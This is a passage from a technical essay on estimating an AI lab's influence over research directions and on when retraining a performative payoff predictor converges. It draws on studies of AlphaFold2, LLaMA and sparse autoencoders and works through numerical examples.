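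AlphaFold2 is also an example of a lab changing the data that future AI systems will train on. Mohnen and Gans found that structures with new kinds of fold became less common, while those showing known proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules became more common. Neither study gives a value for P_topic, because the units are proteins and the results do not show how each research group would have divided its effort.

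Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, followed individual researchers after Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023. He compared about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models with about 4,800 contributors to popular software projects outside AI. He left out Meta's employees, as a measurement of P would require. The language-model researchers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group's, depending on the method and the period.

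These estimates measure how much researchers did, not whether they changed direction. Before the release, the researchers' activity was already rising moderately faster than the comparison group's. OpenAI also released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. When Habibi used only the days before GPT-4, he still found an increase, but a smaller one. He collected his list of papers in January 2024, so his sample could include people who took up language models because of LLaMA. Selecting researchers partly for what they did after the release would exaggerate the effect.

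The software developers in the comparison group were unlikely to change their work because of LLaMA, which limits interference. But they were also less likely to follow the same trend as AI researchers in early 2023, when interest in language models was growing quickly.

### Selection, timing and too few events

A lab usually backs topics it expects to grow, so a topic may rise after a release for the same reason the lab chose it. Accurate payoff prediction makes this confounding worse. If the lab had correctly predicted that the topic in the example would gain two points more than its matches even without the release, the release would account for only one of the three points.

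Matching on past growth cannot solve this if the predictor uses other information. If the lab shared the predictor's scores, an investigator could compare promoted topics with unpromoted ones that had the same score. If the lab promoted every topic above some threshold, the investigator could compare topics just above it with topics just below, as Narayanan and Kalyanam did with advertisements. But they had data on many thousands of searches, while a lab might rank only a few dozen topics, with two or three near the threshold.

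Choosing events after seeing what followed can introduce a similar bias. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for papers that redirected research among 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. He called a paper a "topic initiator" if its topic's average share over the next three years was at least double its average over the previous two. The topics of these papers grew 7.55-fold, but the definition guaranteed that they would at least double. The definition also depends only on a paper's topic and year, so every paper on the same topic that year qualifies, even if nobody read it. Studying only a lab's most famous releases would introduce the same selection bias, since some of them are famous because the field followed them.

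Groups may also respond before the event. Suppose rumours about the lab's tool had already raised the topic's share from 3.5% to 4% before its release. Without the tool or the rumours, the share would have risen from 3.5% to 5.5%, so the full effect is 3.5 points. Measuring from 4% misses the early response, but starting the comparison before anyone could have heard the rumours would include it. Azoulay and colleagues checked for anticipation by separating the 185 scientists who died suddenly from the 229 who died after a long illness, and their main results held for both groups.

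Publication delays cause the opposite error, because the response to an event takes time to appear in print. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) used papers to study whether AlphaFold led structural biologists to work with computer scientists more often. It found no significant effect in 2020 and attributed this to slow publication. The estimated effect declined from 2022 to 2024, possibly because easier tools let biologists manage without a specialist. A study of a single year could therefore have missed the effect (in 2020) or underestimated its peak (in 2024).

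Code repositories, job advertisements and grant applications change sooner than papers do. Habibi could measure changes week by week because he used data on code. But these records are harder to sort by topic, and a lab's release may change how much code people share without changing what they study.

The number of events is a harder limit, since a lab may make only a few major releases. Suppose the gap between a topic and its matches has a standard deviation of 2 points when there is no release. A gap of at least 3 points in either direction would arise by chance about 13% of the time. If ten independent releases had an average effect of 3 points, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. One way to judge a single event is to repeat the calculation for topics without a release and see how often the gap is as large. With 19 such topics,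 the treated topic would still have a one-in-twenty chance of showing the largest gap by luck.

Because P is defined as the largest effect of any action, it is also easy to overestimate. Suppose an investigator estimates the effects of ten actions, each with a standard error of 1 point, and none of them has any effect. The largest of the ten estimates will still be about 1.5 points on average, so reporting it as a lower bound on P would exaggerate the lab's power. Estimating the average of the ten effects avoids this problem, and that average is a valid lower bound because it cannot exceed the maximum. Alternatively, the investigator could use half the data to pick the most effective action and the other half to estimate its effect.

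### DeepSeek-R1 and sparse autoencoders

The effect of DeepSeek-R1 on research would be hard to isolate. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems at length, in January 2025, and anyone could download its weights and build on it. But OpenAI had released o1, an earlier reasoning model, in September 2024, so work on reasoning was probably already growing. DeepSeek also described how it had trained R1, so researchers could use the model, the method or both. A simple comparison of reasoning with other topics would include the field's response to o1 and could not separate the effect of the model from that of the method. An investigator might do better to follow Hill and Stein and compare problems for which R1 offered something new with problems for which researchers already had a suitable open model.

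A lab's withdrawal from a line of research may look like a cleaner test of its effect on the field, because it gives outsiders no new tool. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to explain how AI models work internally, listed its two main goals in an April 2024 update as scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying them further. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team announced that they were giving lower priority to basic research on the method.

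This announcement also contained new information, so it did not isolate the lab's influence. It included an experiment on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler method. Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have been enough to change their plans, but that other groups had found similar problems. They also suggested that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. An outside group that then left the topic might have been persuaded by DeepMind's experiment, by the other groups' results or by the decision itself.

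Suppose 15 groups would leave if the lab published only its experiment, 5 if it announced only its decision, and 22 if it did both. The decision accounts for 5 departures if the experiment is unpublished and 7 if it is published. Counting the departures after the real announcement could at best give the combined figure. P for the whole announcement would include all 22 groups, because both the experiment and the decision came from the lab. It would exclude any groups that would have left anyway because of other people's results.

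Comparison topics would also be hard to find. The announcement praised linear probes and listed other directions the team planned to explore, so it may have increased outside work on those topics while reducing work on sparse autoencoders. Using those topics for comparison would then exaggerate the decline.

The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability, the wider area that includes sparse autoencoders (AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, 2025). *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) then described a broader change by the DeepMind team, away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods that researchers can test on practical tasks. An investigator would therefore have one month before the first of these competing signals and about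 nine before the second, which is a short time for groups to change topic and publish.

Withdrawals for reasons unrelated to the topic's promise would be more informative. A company might close a team during general budget cuts, or the team's leader might leave because of illness. If outsiders knew the reason, they would learn little about the topic's promise from the withdrawal, and their response would mainly reflect the loss of jobs, software and collaborators. An unexplained withdrawal could still affect their view of the topic, because they might assume that the lab had seen disappointing results.

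### Promoting topics by lot

A lab could avoid many of these problems by making some of its choices at random. When it ranks topics about equally, it could draw lots to decide which to promote, as some research funders already do with applications of similar merit. Ochiai and Matsuo describe randomly assigning research topics as ideal but impractical, because nobody can force researchers to write about a given topic. But a lab's lottery would randomise only the lab's own actions, much as Powermeter randomised the order of search results, and outside groups would remain free to respond.

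The lab would first list pairs of equally ranked topics and the outside groups to follow. It would then choose one topic from each pair at random and promote it in a specified way, for example by publishing results, releasing software and offering grants. It would not promote the other topic in any of these ways during the study. The investigator would measure what the outside groups work on at dates fixed in advance, such as one, two and three years later, and average the differences between the paired topics. Because chance decides which topic the lab promotes, the lab's expectations about which topics will grow cannot explain the average difference.

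Suppose the change in a topic's share has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point among equally ranked topics, and promotion adds 1.2 points. The lab would then need about 13 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. If it could spare three pairs a year, collecting them would take more than four years.

Randomisation does not remove interference, since groups may still move from the unpromoted topic to the promoted one. A two-stage random draw can measure this movement. Suppose the lab sorts 40 topics into ten clusters of four, chosen so that groups rarely move between clusters. It randomly picks five clusters, then randomly picks one topic to promote in each. The table gives invented results.

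| Topics | Average share of outside papers |
|---|---|
| Promoted | 3.2% |
| Unpromoted, in a cluster with a promoted topic | 1.6% |
| Unpromoted, in a cluster without one | 2.0% |

Comparing promoted topics with their neighbours gives an effect of 1.6 percentage points. Based on the clusters without promotion, however, each topic would otherwise have had a 2% share, so promotion added only 1.2 points. The three neighbours lost 0.4 points each, which accounts for the entire gain. Each promotion therefore moved at least 1.2% of the field's papers, and P_topic is at least 0.012 if papers reflect effort. The clusters would have to be large enough to contain most of the movement between topics, but larger clusters would leave the lab with fewer to randomise.

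The lab would also have to decide whether to tell outsiders that it had chosen a topic at random. If it did, they would have no reason to think the topic better than the equally ranked alternative, and the measured effect would come mainly from the published results, software and money. Otherwise, the effect would also include the influence of their trust in the lab's judgement. A lab could announce in advance that it settles some close decisions at random without saying which ones, though this might weaken the trust it was trying to measure.

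The lottery would measure the effect of promoting topics that the lab considers nearly equal. The field might respond more strongly to the lab's first choice, especially if the lab had better results on that topic. The lower bound would still hold as long as the action set includes the promotions in the lottery.

The draw would also improve the data the lab uses to retrain its payoff predictor. The lab could compare the success rates of promoted and unpromoted topics that it had ranked equally, and so estimate how much of the success of high-scoring topics was due to its promoting them.

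## How much influence breaks the guarantee that retraining settles

Whether a lab's payoff predictor will settle depends on both the lab's influence and how strongly each refit reacts to a change in the data, so an estimate of influence alone is not enough to tell. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data's sensitivity to the model, multiplied by the model's sensitivity to the data, is less than 1.

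The convergence ratio, ρ = εβ/γ, is an upper bound on this product. As before, ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model's parameters. β/γ limits how far the best-fitting parameters can move per unit of shift in the data. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance.

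Four rounds of retraining remove at least 90% of the starting distance when ρ = 0.5, but removing that much may take 22 rounds when ρ = 0.9. If the lab refits its predictor once a year, a ratio just below 1 therefore guarantees very little convergence within a researcher's career.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers predictive models in general, and applying it to research is an extension. Suppose the payoff predictor is a single number θ, the lab's forecast of the average project's payoff. A project's actual payoff is z, and the loss is ½(θ − z)². If every project responds to the forecast, the average payoff is μ + kθ, where μ is the average payoff when the forecast is zero and k is how much the average payoff changes when the forecast rises by one unit. A positive k makes the forecast self-fulfilling, and a negative k represents crowding. The best fit under this loss is the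 average of the observed payoffs, so retraining changes the forecast from θₜ in round t to θₜ₊₁ = μ + kθₜ in the next round.

The loss must be strongly convex, which means it curves upward everywhere with a second derivative of at least γ. In the example, the second derivative is 1, so γ = 1. A shift in the data tilts the loss curve and moves its lowest point, but that point moves less when the loss curves more sharply.

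The loss must also be smooth in the data, meaning that its slope with respect to θ changes by at most β when a case changes by one unit. The slope in the example is θ − z, so β = 1. The original theorem also required a similar limit on how the slope changes with the parameters, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a shorter proof that doesn't need it.

Finally, there must be a finite ε such that the Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(φ), the data distributions produced by two models, is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. In the example, raising the forecast by one unit moves every payoff by k, so ε and ρ both equal |k|.

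The ratio ρ has no units, because ε converts parameters into data and β/γ converts data back into parameters. Expressing the forecast in different units would change all three constants but leave ρ the same.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of these conditions is missing. For instance, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss has no curvature in θ, so each refit moves θ to one end of its range. Starting from θ = 1, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever for any positive ε, however small.

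### Why retraining brings different models together

The proof compares two models, θ and φ. Retraining on the data that θ produces gives model a, and retraining on the data that φ produces gives model b. The aim is to show that a and b are closer together than θ and φ.

1. Since b is the best fit to D(φ), the average slope of the loss at b is zero on those data.
2. Replacing D(φ) with D(θ) shifts the data by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, where ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the two models. The slope at b therefore changes by at most β times this, so on D(θ) its size is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
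3. On D(θ), the best fit is a. Because the loss is strongly convex, the size of its slope at b is at least γ‖a − b‖.

The second and third steps together give γ‖a − b‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by γ gives

‖a − b‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

(If b lies at the edge of the allowed range of parameters, the slope there may not be zero. The original proof handles this case with an inequality and reaches the same result.)

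For example, let k = 0.5 and consider forecasts of 1 and 3. They produce average payoffs of μ + 0.5 and μ + 1.5, so refitting narrows the gap between them from 2 to 1, and another round narrows it to 0.5. When a procedure shrinks every distance by at least a fixed proportion, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one point stays fixed, which here is the stable model. Setting φ equal to the stable model shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most ρ.

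In the example, the distance shrinks by exactly ρ, so no better general rate is possible under these assumptions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) formally proves that the rate is tight.

### The critical share

Most of the data on research payoffs may have nothing to do with one lab's predictor. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extended the theorem to data that respond only in part. Let s be the lab's share, meaning the fraction of the data that responds to its model. Other causes determine the remaining 1 − s. If Q is the distribution of the unresponsive data, the lab sees the mixture

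sD(θ) + (1 − s)Q.

A change of model moves only the first part, so the whole dataset shifts by at most sε per unit of change in the model. Putting sε in place of ε in the proof gives a weaker condition:

sεβ/γ < 1.

The critical share is therefore γ/(εβ), or 1/ρ, where ρ is still the ratio that would apply if all the data responded. If ρ is 5, the lab loses the guarantee once a fifth of the data responds. If ρ is below 1, it keeps the guarantee even if all the data responds.

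In the example, the unresponsive projects have an average payoff of μ, so the overall average is μ + skθ. When k is 2 or −2, ρ is 2 and the critical share is 0.5. The table uses μ = 1 and a starting forecast of zero.

| Feedback | Lab's share | Forecasts in rounds 0 to 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling (k = 2) | 0.3 | 0, 1, 1.60, 1.96, 2.18, 2.31 | Settles at 2.5 |
| Self-fulfilling (k = 2) | 0.6 | 0, 1, 2.20, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | Runs away |
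| Crowding (k = −2) | 0.3 | 0, 1, 0.40, 0.76, 0.54, 0.67 | Settles at 1/1.6 = 0.625 |
| Crowding (k = −2) | 0.6 | 0, 1, −0.20, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 | Swings ever wider |

When the lab's share is 0.3, each round of retraining removes 40% of the distance to the stable model under both self-fulfilling and crowding feedback. When the share is 0.6, each round increases the distance by 20%. Self-fulfilling feedback still has a stable model at that share, at a forecast of −5, but retraining moves away from it. When the share is exactly 0.5, the self-fulfilling forecast rises by 1 every round and has no stable model, while the crowding forecast alternates between 0 and 1.

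Retraining can settle on a forecast that is poor even by the lab's own measure. At the stable forecast of 2.5, the responsive projects yield 6 on average and the others yield 1. The forecast matches the overall average but is far from both groups, which adds 2.625 to the loss on top of the ordinary scatter. The optimal forecast is only 0.4. It discourages the responsive projects from doing well, which keeps their average at 1.8, close to the others' 1, and reduces that part of the loss to 0.42.

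The lab's share of the data differs from its share of publications, and it can be high even when outsiders ignore the lab. Performative power over the field excludes the lab's own staff, but a lab would probably also train its predictor on its own projects, which respond to the predictor through the lab's budget. Suppose 40% of the projects in the data are the lab's own and all of them respond, while only a fifth of the outside projects do. Then s is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, just above the critical share. If the lab gathered enough outside data to bring its own projects down to 20% of the total, s would fall to 0.36, which would restore the guarantee without changing the lab's influence over anyone.

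The critical share also applies only to a given strength of response. If some projects respond more strongly than others, the condition depends on the average sensitivity. 10% of the data with a sensitivity of 8 contributes as much to the ratio as 40% with a sensitivity of 2.

Making the loss more strongly curved can also restore the guarantee. Suppose the lab adds a penalty of ¼θ² for extreme forecasts, which raises γ from 1 to 1.5 and the critical share from 0.5 to 0.75. With self-fulfilling feedback and a share of 0.6, retraining now settles at 3.33. But the average payoff at that forecast is 5, so the penalty makes the predictor stable at the expense of making it systematically too low.

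### When the rest of the data drifts

The unresponsive data may change as hardware improves or funders change priorities. The stable model then moves, and retraining has to follow it. Suppose the lab's share is 0.3 and k is 2, and the average payoff of the unresponsive projects rises by 0.1 per round. The stable forecast rises by 0.175 per round, and the lab's forecast eventually trails it by about 0.44.

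A smaller share for the lab therefore has mixed effects, because it weakens the feedback but leaves more of the data to outside causes. Lee and Zrnic showed this in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, in which some applicants changed their features in response to the model and others did not. A larger unresponsive group helped retraining stay close to the stable model if that group stayed the same from round to round, but made retraining do worse if the group changed at random every round.

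The condition uses the largest share the lab has in any round, so a single year of unusually strong influence can remove the guarantee for the whole period. The model also assumes that the outside data is independent of the lab, which would be wrong if other labs retrained their predictors in response to the lab's choices.

### Why low performative power is not enough

A lab can't tell from its performative power, P, alone whether retraining will settle. Hardt and colleagues showed that any two available models produce data at most 2P apart. This limits the total shift in the data, but convergence depends on the shift per unit of change in the model, which can be large even when the total shift is small.

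In the earlier example, groups enter a research direction only if the lab gives it at least a 50% chance of success, and their projects succeed 20% of the time if they enter and 80% if they don't. If a tenth of projects respond this way and the rest succeed half the time regardless, the overall success rate is 47% when the lab forecasts 50% or more, and 53% otherwise. A lab that forecasts 53% will observe 47%, and if it refits its forecast to 47%, it will observe 53%, so retraining never settles. P is only 0.06 if each project's luck is otherwise unchanged. But ε is infinite, because the success rate jumps at the 50% threshold even when the forecasts on either side are arbitrarily close. The condition therefore fails if any share of projects above zero responds this way.

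A low P does limit how much the model can swing. The contraction proof shows that two refits differ by at most β/γ times the distance between their datasets. That distance is at most 2P, so the refits can differ by at most 2βP/γ. In the threshold example, this bound is 12 percentage points and the actual swing is 6. A lab with little power may have a predictor that never settles, but the swings may be too small to matter.

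Abrupt responses are plausible in research because budgets often depend on rankings. If a lab assigns most of its staff to the direction with the highest score, and the top two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in either score can move most of the staff to the other direction. Dividing staff in proportion to the scores would make the response more gradual, even if the lab could still move the field just as far by changing its scores a lot.

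P can also be high when retraining is guaranteed to settle. Suppose k is 0.1, every project responds, and the lab could raise its forecast by 100 units. The lab could then raise average payoffs by 10, but retraining would still settle quickly because ρ is only 0.1.

In the linear example, we can calculate the critical value of P. Let R be the largest change the lab could make to its present forecast. A change of R moves the responsive projects by |k|R and leaves the others alone, so P = s|k|R. The condition for convergence is then

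P < (γ/β)R.

Since β and γ are both 1 here, the lab loses the guarantee when it can move the average payoff by as much as it can move its own forecast. The critical P is 0.5 if the lab can change its forecast by at most 0.5, and 5 if it can change it by at most 5, even though the field responds to each unit of change in the forecast in the same way. So the guarantee doesn't fail at the same value of P in every case.

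### What a measured effect can establish

A causal estimate of one model change's effect on the data gives a lower bound on the sensitivity. Suppose the lab raises its forecast from 1 to 1.5, and an investigator finds that this raised the average payoff by 0.6. The data moved by at least 1.2 per unit of change in the model, so with β = γ the convergence ratio for the whole dataset is at least 1.2 and the condition fails. The investigator does not need to know s, because the estimate covers responsive and unresponsive projects together.

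If the average payoff had risen by only 0.4, the ratio would be at least 0.8. This would not settle whether the condition holds, since the response might be steeper between two other forecasts. Even many such measurements cannot prove that it holds unless the investigator also has grounds for ruling out a steeper response between the forecasts tested. Perdomo and colleagues knew the sensitivity in their credit simulation because they had written the rule for how applicants responded.

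Sampling error makes even the negative conclusion difficult to draw. If the estimated rise of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.15, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.31 to 0.89. The corresponding ratio then ranges from about 0.6 to 1.8, so the investigator could not tell whether the lab had crossed the threshold.

The sensitivity estimate must also use the change in the training data, which can be smaller than P. In the earlier example, 20 groups moved from topic A to topic B and 10 moved the other way, so P was 0.30 but the field's totals changed by only 0.10. If the training data record topics but not groups, the distance between the two datasets is 0.10. Dividing P by the change in the model would therefore overstate the sensitivity threefold.

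The studies of AlphaFold2 and scientific prizes cannot supply a value of ε, because they estimate the effect of a release or an award, and nobody knows what change in a payoff predictor would have led to that release or award. To estimate ε, a lab would have to record how its scores changed, which decisions followed, and how the payoffs in its training data responded.

The lab's own series of refits provides another check. The contraction proof implies that each change in the model is at most ρ times the previous one, with sε replacing ε if only part of the data responds. In the runaway case, the successive changes are 1, 1.2 and 1.44, so ρ must be at least 1.2. This calculation needs no control group, but it assumes that nothing else is changing the data. New funding that grew by 20% a year could produce the same series even if the lab had no influence on the field.

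### Neural networks

Strong convexity poorly describes the models a lab would probably use. A neural network's loss usually has many low points across its parameters. Two networks with very different parameters can also give every project the same score, so the field has no reason to respond to them differently.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measured changes in a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when the prediction comes from a neural network. They proved that retraining converges to unique predictions under a condition similar to ρ < 1 if the set of available prediction functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Real networks do not generally satisfy this, but Mofakhami et al. also proved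 that, for squared error and under a stricter condition, retraining converges to the neighbourhood of a stable model. The neighbourhood is smaller if the networks can approximate the ideal predictions more closely.

The drawback is a more demanding measure of how much the data change, the χ² divergence. For each kind of case, it squares the change in frequency and divides by the original frequency, then adds up the results. If one kind of project grows from 1% to 3% of the data, it contributes 0.04. If another grows by the same two percentage points from 0.01%, it contributes 4. If a kind of project is new to the data, the divergence is infinite.

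This is awkward for research, where a successful prediction may lead people to try something entirely new. Returning to the Wasserstein distance would not restore the guarantee, because Mofakhami and colleagues found an example in which retraining alternates between two models forever, however small the sensitivity measured with that distance. A lab might avoid the infinite value by describing projects in broad categories that always have some members, but its predictor would then miss differences between projects in the same category.

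People may respond to the decisions based on a prediction rather than to the prediction itself, as when outside research groups see a lab's hiring but not its scores. Mofakhami and colleagues note that this happens in many applications, and they leave that case for later work.

### Slow responses and older data

The basic theorem also assumes that the field adapts fully before each refit and that past models have no lasting effect. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) includes memory by writing the data in round t as Dₜ = Ψ(Dₜ₋₁, θₜ₋₁), where the rule Ψ combines the previous data with the previous model. Khorsandi and colleagues report that Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proved in 2022 that retraining in this setting can converge to a stable pair of model and data. The proof requires a limit on how strongly Ψ responds to its inputs, much like the limit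 on ε. A field that keeps making irreversible discoveries might never reach such a pair.

Memory can help or hurt a lab, depending on the feedback. Suppose that in each round average payoffs move only 40% of the way towards the level the current forecast would eventually produce, and the lab refits to the payoffs it sees. With crowding and a share of 0.6, retraining now settles, because the lab corrects its forecast before the field has overreacted to it. With self-fulfilling feedback, the forecast still diverges, but more slowly.

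Training on older data has a similar effect. Khorsandi and colleagues report that averaging data from the last two rounds raises the threshold for their version of the convergence ratio from 1 to about 1.155, under conditions based on predictions, like those for neural networks. They also proved that, under the original assumptions, no weighting of past datasets can make the error shrink faster than by a factor of ρ/2 per round in some problems.

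Their threshold does not apply to the linear example, which uses different assumptions, but we can calculate the effect of averaging there directly. The table compares the three procedures for a share of 0.6. The percentages show how much the distance from the stable model changes per round in the long run.

| Procedure | Self-fulfilling (k = 2) | Crowding (k = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full response, latest data only | Grows by 20% | Grows by 20% |
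| 40% of the response per round | Grows by 8% | Shrinks by 88% |
| Full response, average of last two rounds | Grows by about 13% | Shrinks by about 23% |

Old data dampen the swings because a high forecast and the low one that follows it partly cancel out. They can't stop a forecast that keeps rising, since both past rounds push it in the same direction. For k = −2, averaging two rounds raises the critical share from 0.5 to 1, but for k = 2 it stays at 0.5. A lab would therefore need to know which kind of feedback it faces before relying on older data to stabilise its predictor.

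### Small datasets

The convergence theorem also assumes that the lab can find the exact best fit to an unlimited supply of data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining ends up close to the stable model if ρ is below one half. Their proof needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is of little use to a lab that has results for a few dozen research directions.

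Small errors need not build up, however. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which is mainly about several agents retraining at once, gives a bound that also applies to a single lab. If each refit misses the exact best fit by at most η and the contraction factor is α, the model eventually stays within about η/(1 − α) of the stable one. With self-fulfilling feedback and a share of 0.3, α is 0.6, so errors of up to 0.1 per refit leave the forecast within 0.25 of its stable value. If α were 0.95, the same errors could leave it 2 units away. A lab close to the threshold might therefore satisfy the condition and still have a forecast that moves far from its stable value.

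### Failing the condition does not prove divergence

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for retraining to settle. When ρ is 1 or more, retraining fails on some problems, but a particular lab's predictor may still settle. Similarly, Mofakhami and colleagues note that when their condition for neural networks is not met, their theory does not establish whether retraining converges or diverges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that all earlier analyses of retraining assumed ρ < 1, and obtains a different kind of guarantee by choosing at random among past models.

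Perdomo and colleagues' simulation shows that such conditions can be stricter than necessary. It used records of 18,357 loan applicants, who could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Of the values of ε tested, only 0.01 was small enough for the guarantee to apply. The simulation also included a version of retraining that takes one small step towards a better fit in each round. This version converged when ε was small, even though none of the tested values met its condition. Both versions diverged when ε was large.

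One reason for the gap is that ε measures the steepest response anywhere, while retraining may settle where the response is flat. Suppose average payoffs in the linear example cannot fall below 0 or rise above 10. With k = 2 and a share of 0.6, the forecast climbs as before to 7.44 and 9.93, then reaches 10 and stays there. Retraining has settled even though the ratio for the whole dataset is 1.2. With k = −2 and the same limits, the forecast's swings stop widening, and it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The condition fails by the same amount in both cases, so only the shape of the response determines whether retraining settles.

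The field may also stop following a lab whose forecasts are often wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey mentions a 2024 model by Góis and colleagues in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust and so weaken their response. In the crowding example with a share of 0.6, the lab forecasts a payoff of 1.24 in round 3 and then observes −0.49. If a few such errors led enough outside groups to ignore the lab, its share could drop below 0.5 and retraining would begin to settle. A lab whose forecasts are self-fulfilling might not lose trust this way, because payoffs turn out even better than it predicted.

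## What can still be guaranteed above the threshold

A lab whose convergence ratio is 1 or more may have no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues showed this with a forecast between 0 and 1 that produces an outcome of 1 if it is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. (In their version, a forecast of exactly ½ produces 0, which changes nothing important.) The loss is the squared error. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the lab refits its forecast to 1. That produces an outcome of 0, so the lab refits to 0, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The loss in every round is 1, the highest possible. The optimal forecast is ½, with a loss of only 0.25, but it isn't stable because it produces an outcome of 1, which a forecast of 1 would fit perfectly.

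Applied to research, this is an extreme version of the earlier case in which groups enter a direction once the lab's forecast reaches 50%. When the forecast is above 50%, the lab backs the topic and so many groups join that every project fails. Otherwise, every project succeeds. A lab that refits to the latest year's results will back the topic every second year, and its forecast will be wrong every year. Outcomes in real research would change less sharply, but many decisions depend on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites medicine and education as areas where people act once a prediction passes a threshold, which can make outcomes jump at that point.

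### Why a stable model can be hard to find

Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists however large ρ is, provided that the data respond continuously with a finite ε, the parameters have a limited range, and the loss is convex and continuous. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is only slightly above 1.

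PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist but no known method always finds one quickly. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A fast general method for finding stable models would also find Nash equilibria quickly in every game, which computer scientists generally think is impossible.

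The proof turns a hard problem, finding a fixed point of a function T (a value x with T(x) = x), into a retraining problem. Anagnostides and colleagues choose the population's response so that refitting turns a model x into (1 − λ)x + λT(x). Refitting leaves x unchanged exactly when T does, so finding a stable model also finds a fixed point of T. If λ is small, each refit changes the model only a little, and ρ is barely above 1. But a gap of e between a model and its refit then means a larger gap, e/λ, between x and T(x), so the search has to be more precise. The problem therefore becomes hard at a ρ very close to 1 only when the lab needs great accuracy. With squared error and a linear response, for example, finding a model that is stable to within 0.001 is hard for some problems with a ρ of at most 1.07.

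This result concerns the worst cases in a large class of problems, and nobody has shown that a real research field is one of them. The difficulty also depends on the number of parameters. The proof applies to two parameters only when the permitted error is extremely small, and with one parameter the stable model can be easy to calculate. In the runaway case from the previous section, where the ratio for the whole dataset was 1.2, the first three forecasts were 0, 1 and 2.2. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to find the stable model from three such forecasts. Dividing the second change by the first gives the strength of the feedback, 1.2. Each refit therefore turns θ into 1 + 1.2θ, which leaves only −5 unchanged. The calculation works only if the response is linear, nothing else is changing the data and there is little noise.

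Even a linear response becomes hard to handle when the parameters have limits. Each parameter of a stable model may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. A lab that knew the response exactly could check each combination by solving a set of linear equations, but the number of combinations grows from 243 with five parameters to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ with 100.

A lab may care less about computing time than about how many times it must try a model on the field and wait for the response. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when ρ is slightly above 1, any method that learns only by observing refits can need exponentially more of them as the number of parameters grows. They also found a fast method that works when ρ exceeds 1 by no more than about the fourth power of the permitted error, or roughly 0.0001 for an error of 0.1.

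### Mixing models instead of choosing one

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, first released in February 2026 and revised in November) avoids these obstacles by letting the lab choose among several models at random. A mixture, which is a set of models with a probability for each, is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

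Their result relies on regret, which compares a lab's record with the best it could have done using one fixed model. If the lab uses model θₜ in round t and then observes zₜ, its regret after T rounds is

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

A method is "no-regret" if this total grows more slowly than T for any data, so that the average regret per round, Regret_T/T, approaches zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that an even mixture of all the models such a method has used is stable to within that average. They assume nothing about how the population responds, so the theorem covers jumps in the response and values of ρ far above 1.

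In the proof, an even mixture gives each of the T models a weight of 1/T, so its average loss is the average over the rounds. The average loss of any alternative model, judged on the same data, is also an average over the rounds. Because stability concerns expected losses and regret concerns losses on the data that actually appeared, the difference between these two averages is the average regret against that alternative plus the average chance error. The lab fixes θₜ before zₜ appears, so the chance error in each round is zero on average, whatever happened earlier, and in expectation only the average regret remains. The population's response doesn't matter because a no-regret method has to work even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data.

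For squared error, retraining on all past data is a no-regret method. In the cut-off example, it sets the forecast to the average of all past outcomes. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571 and so on. After the first two rounds, they are always ½ or a little above it. The table compares this with retraining on only the latest data.

| Rounds | Average loss, latest data only | Average loss, all past data | Average regret, all past data | Theoretical limit on that regret |
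|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
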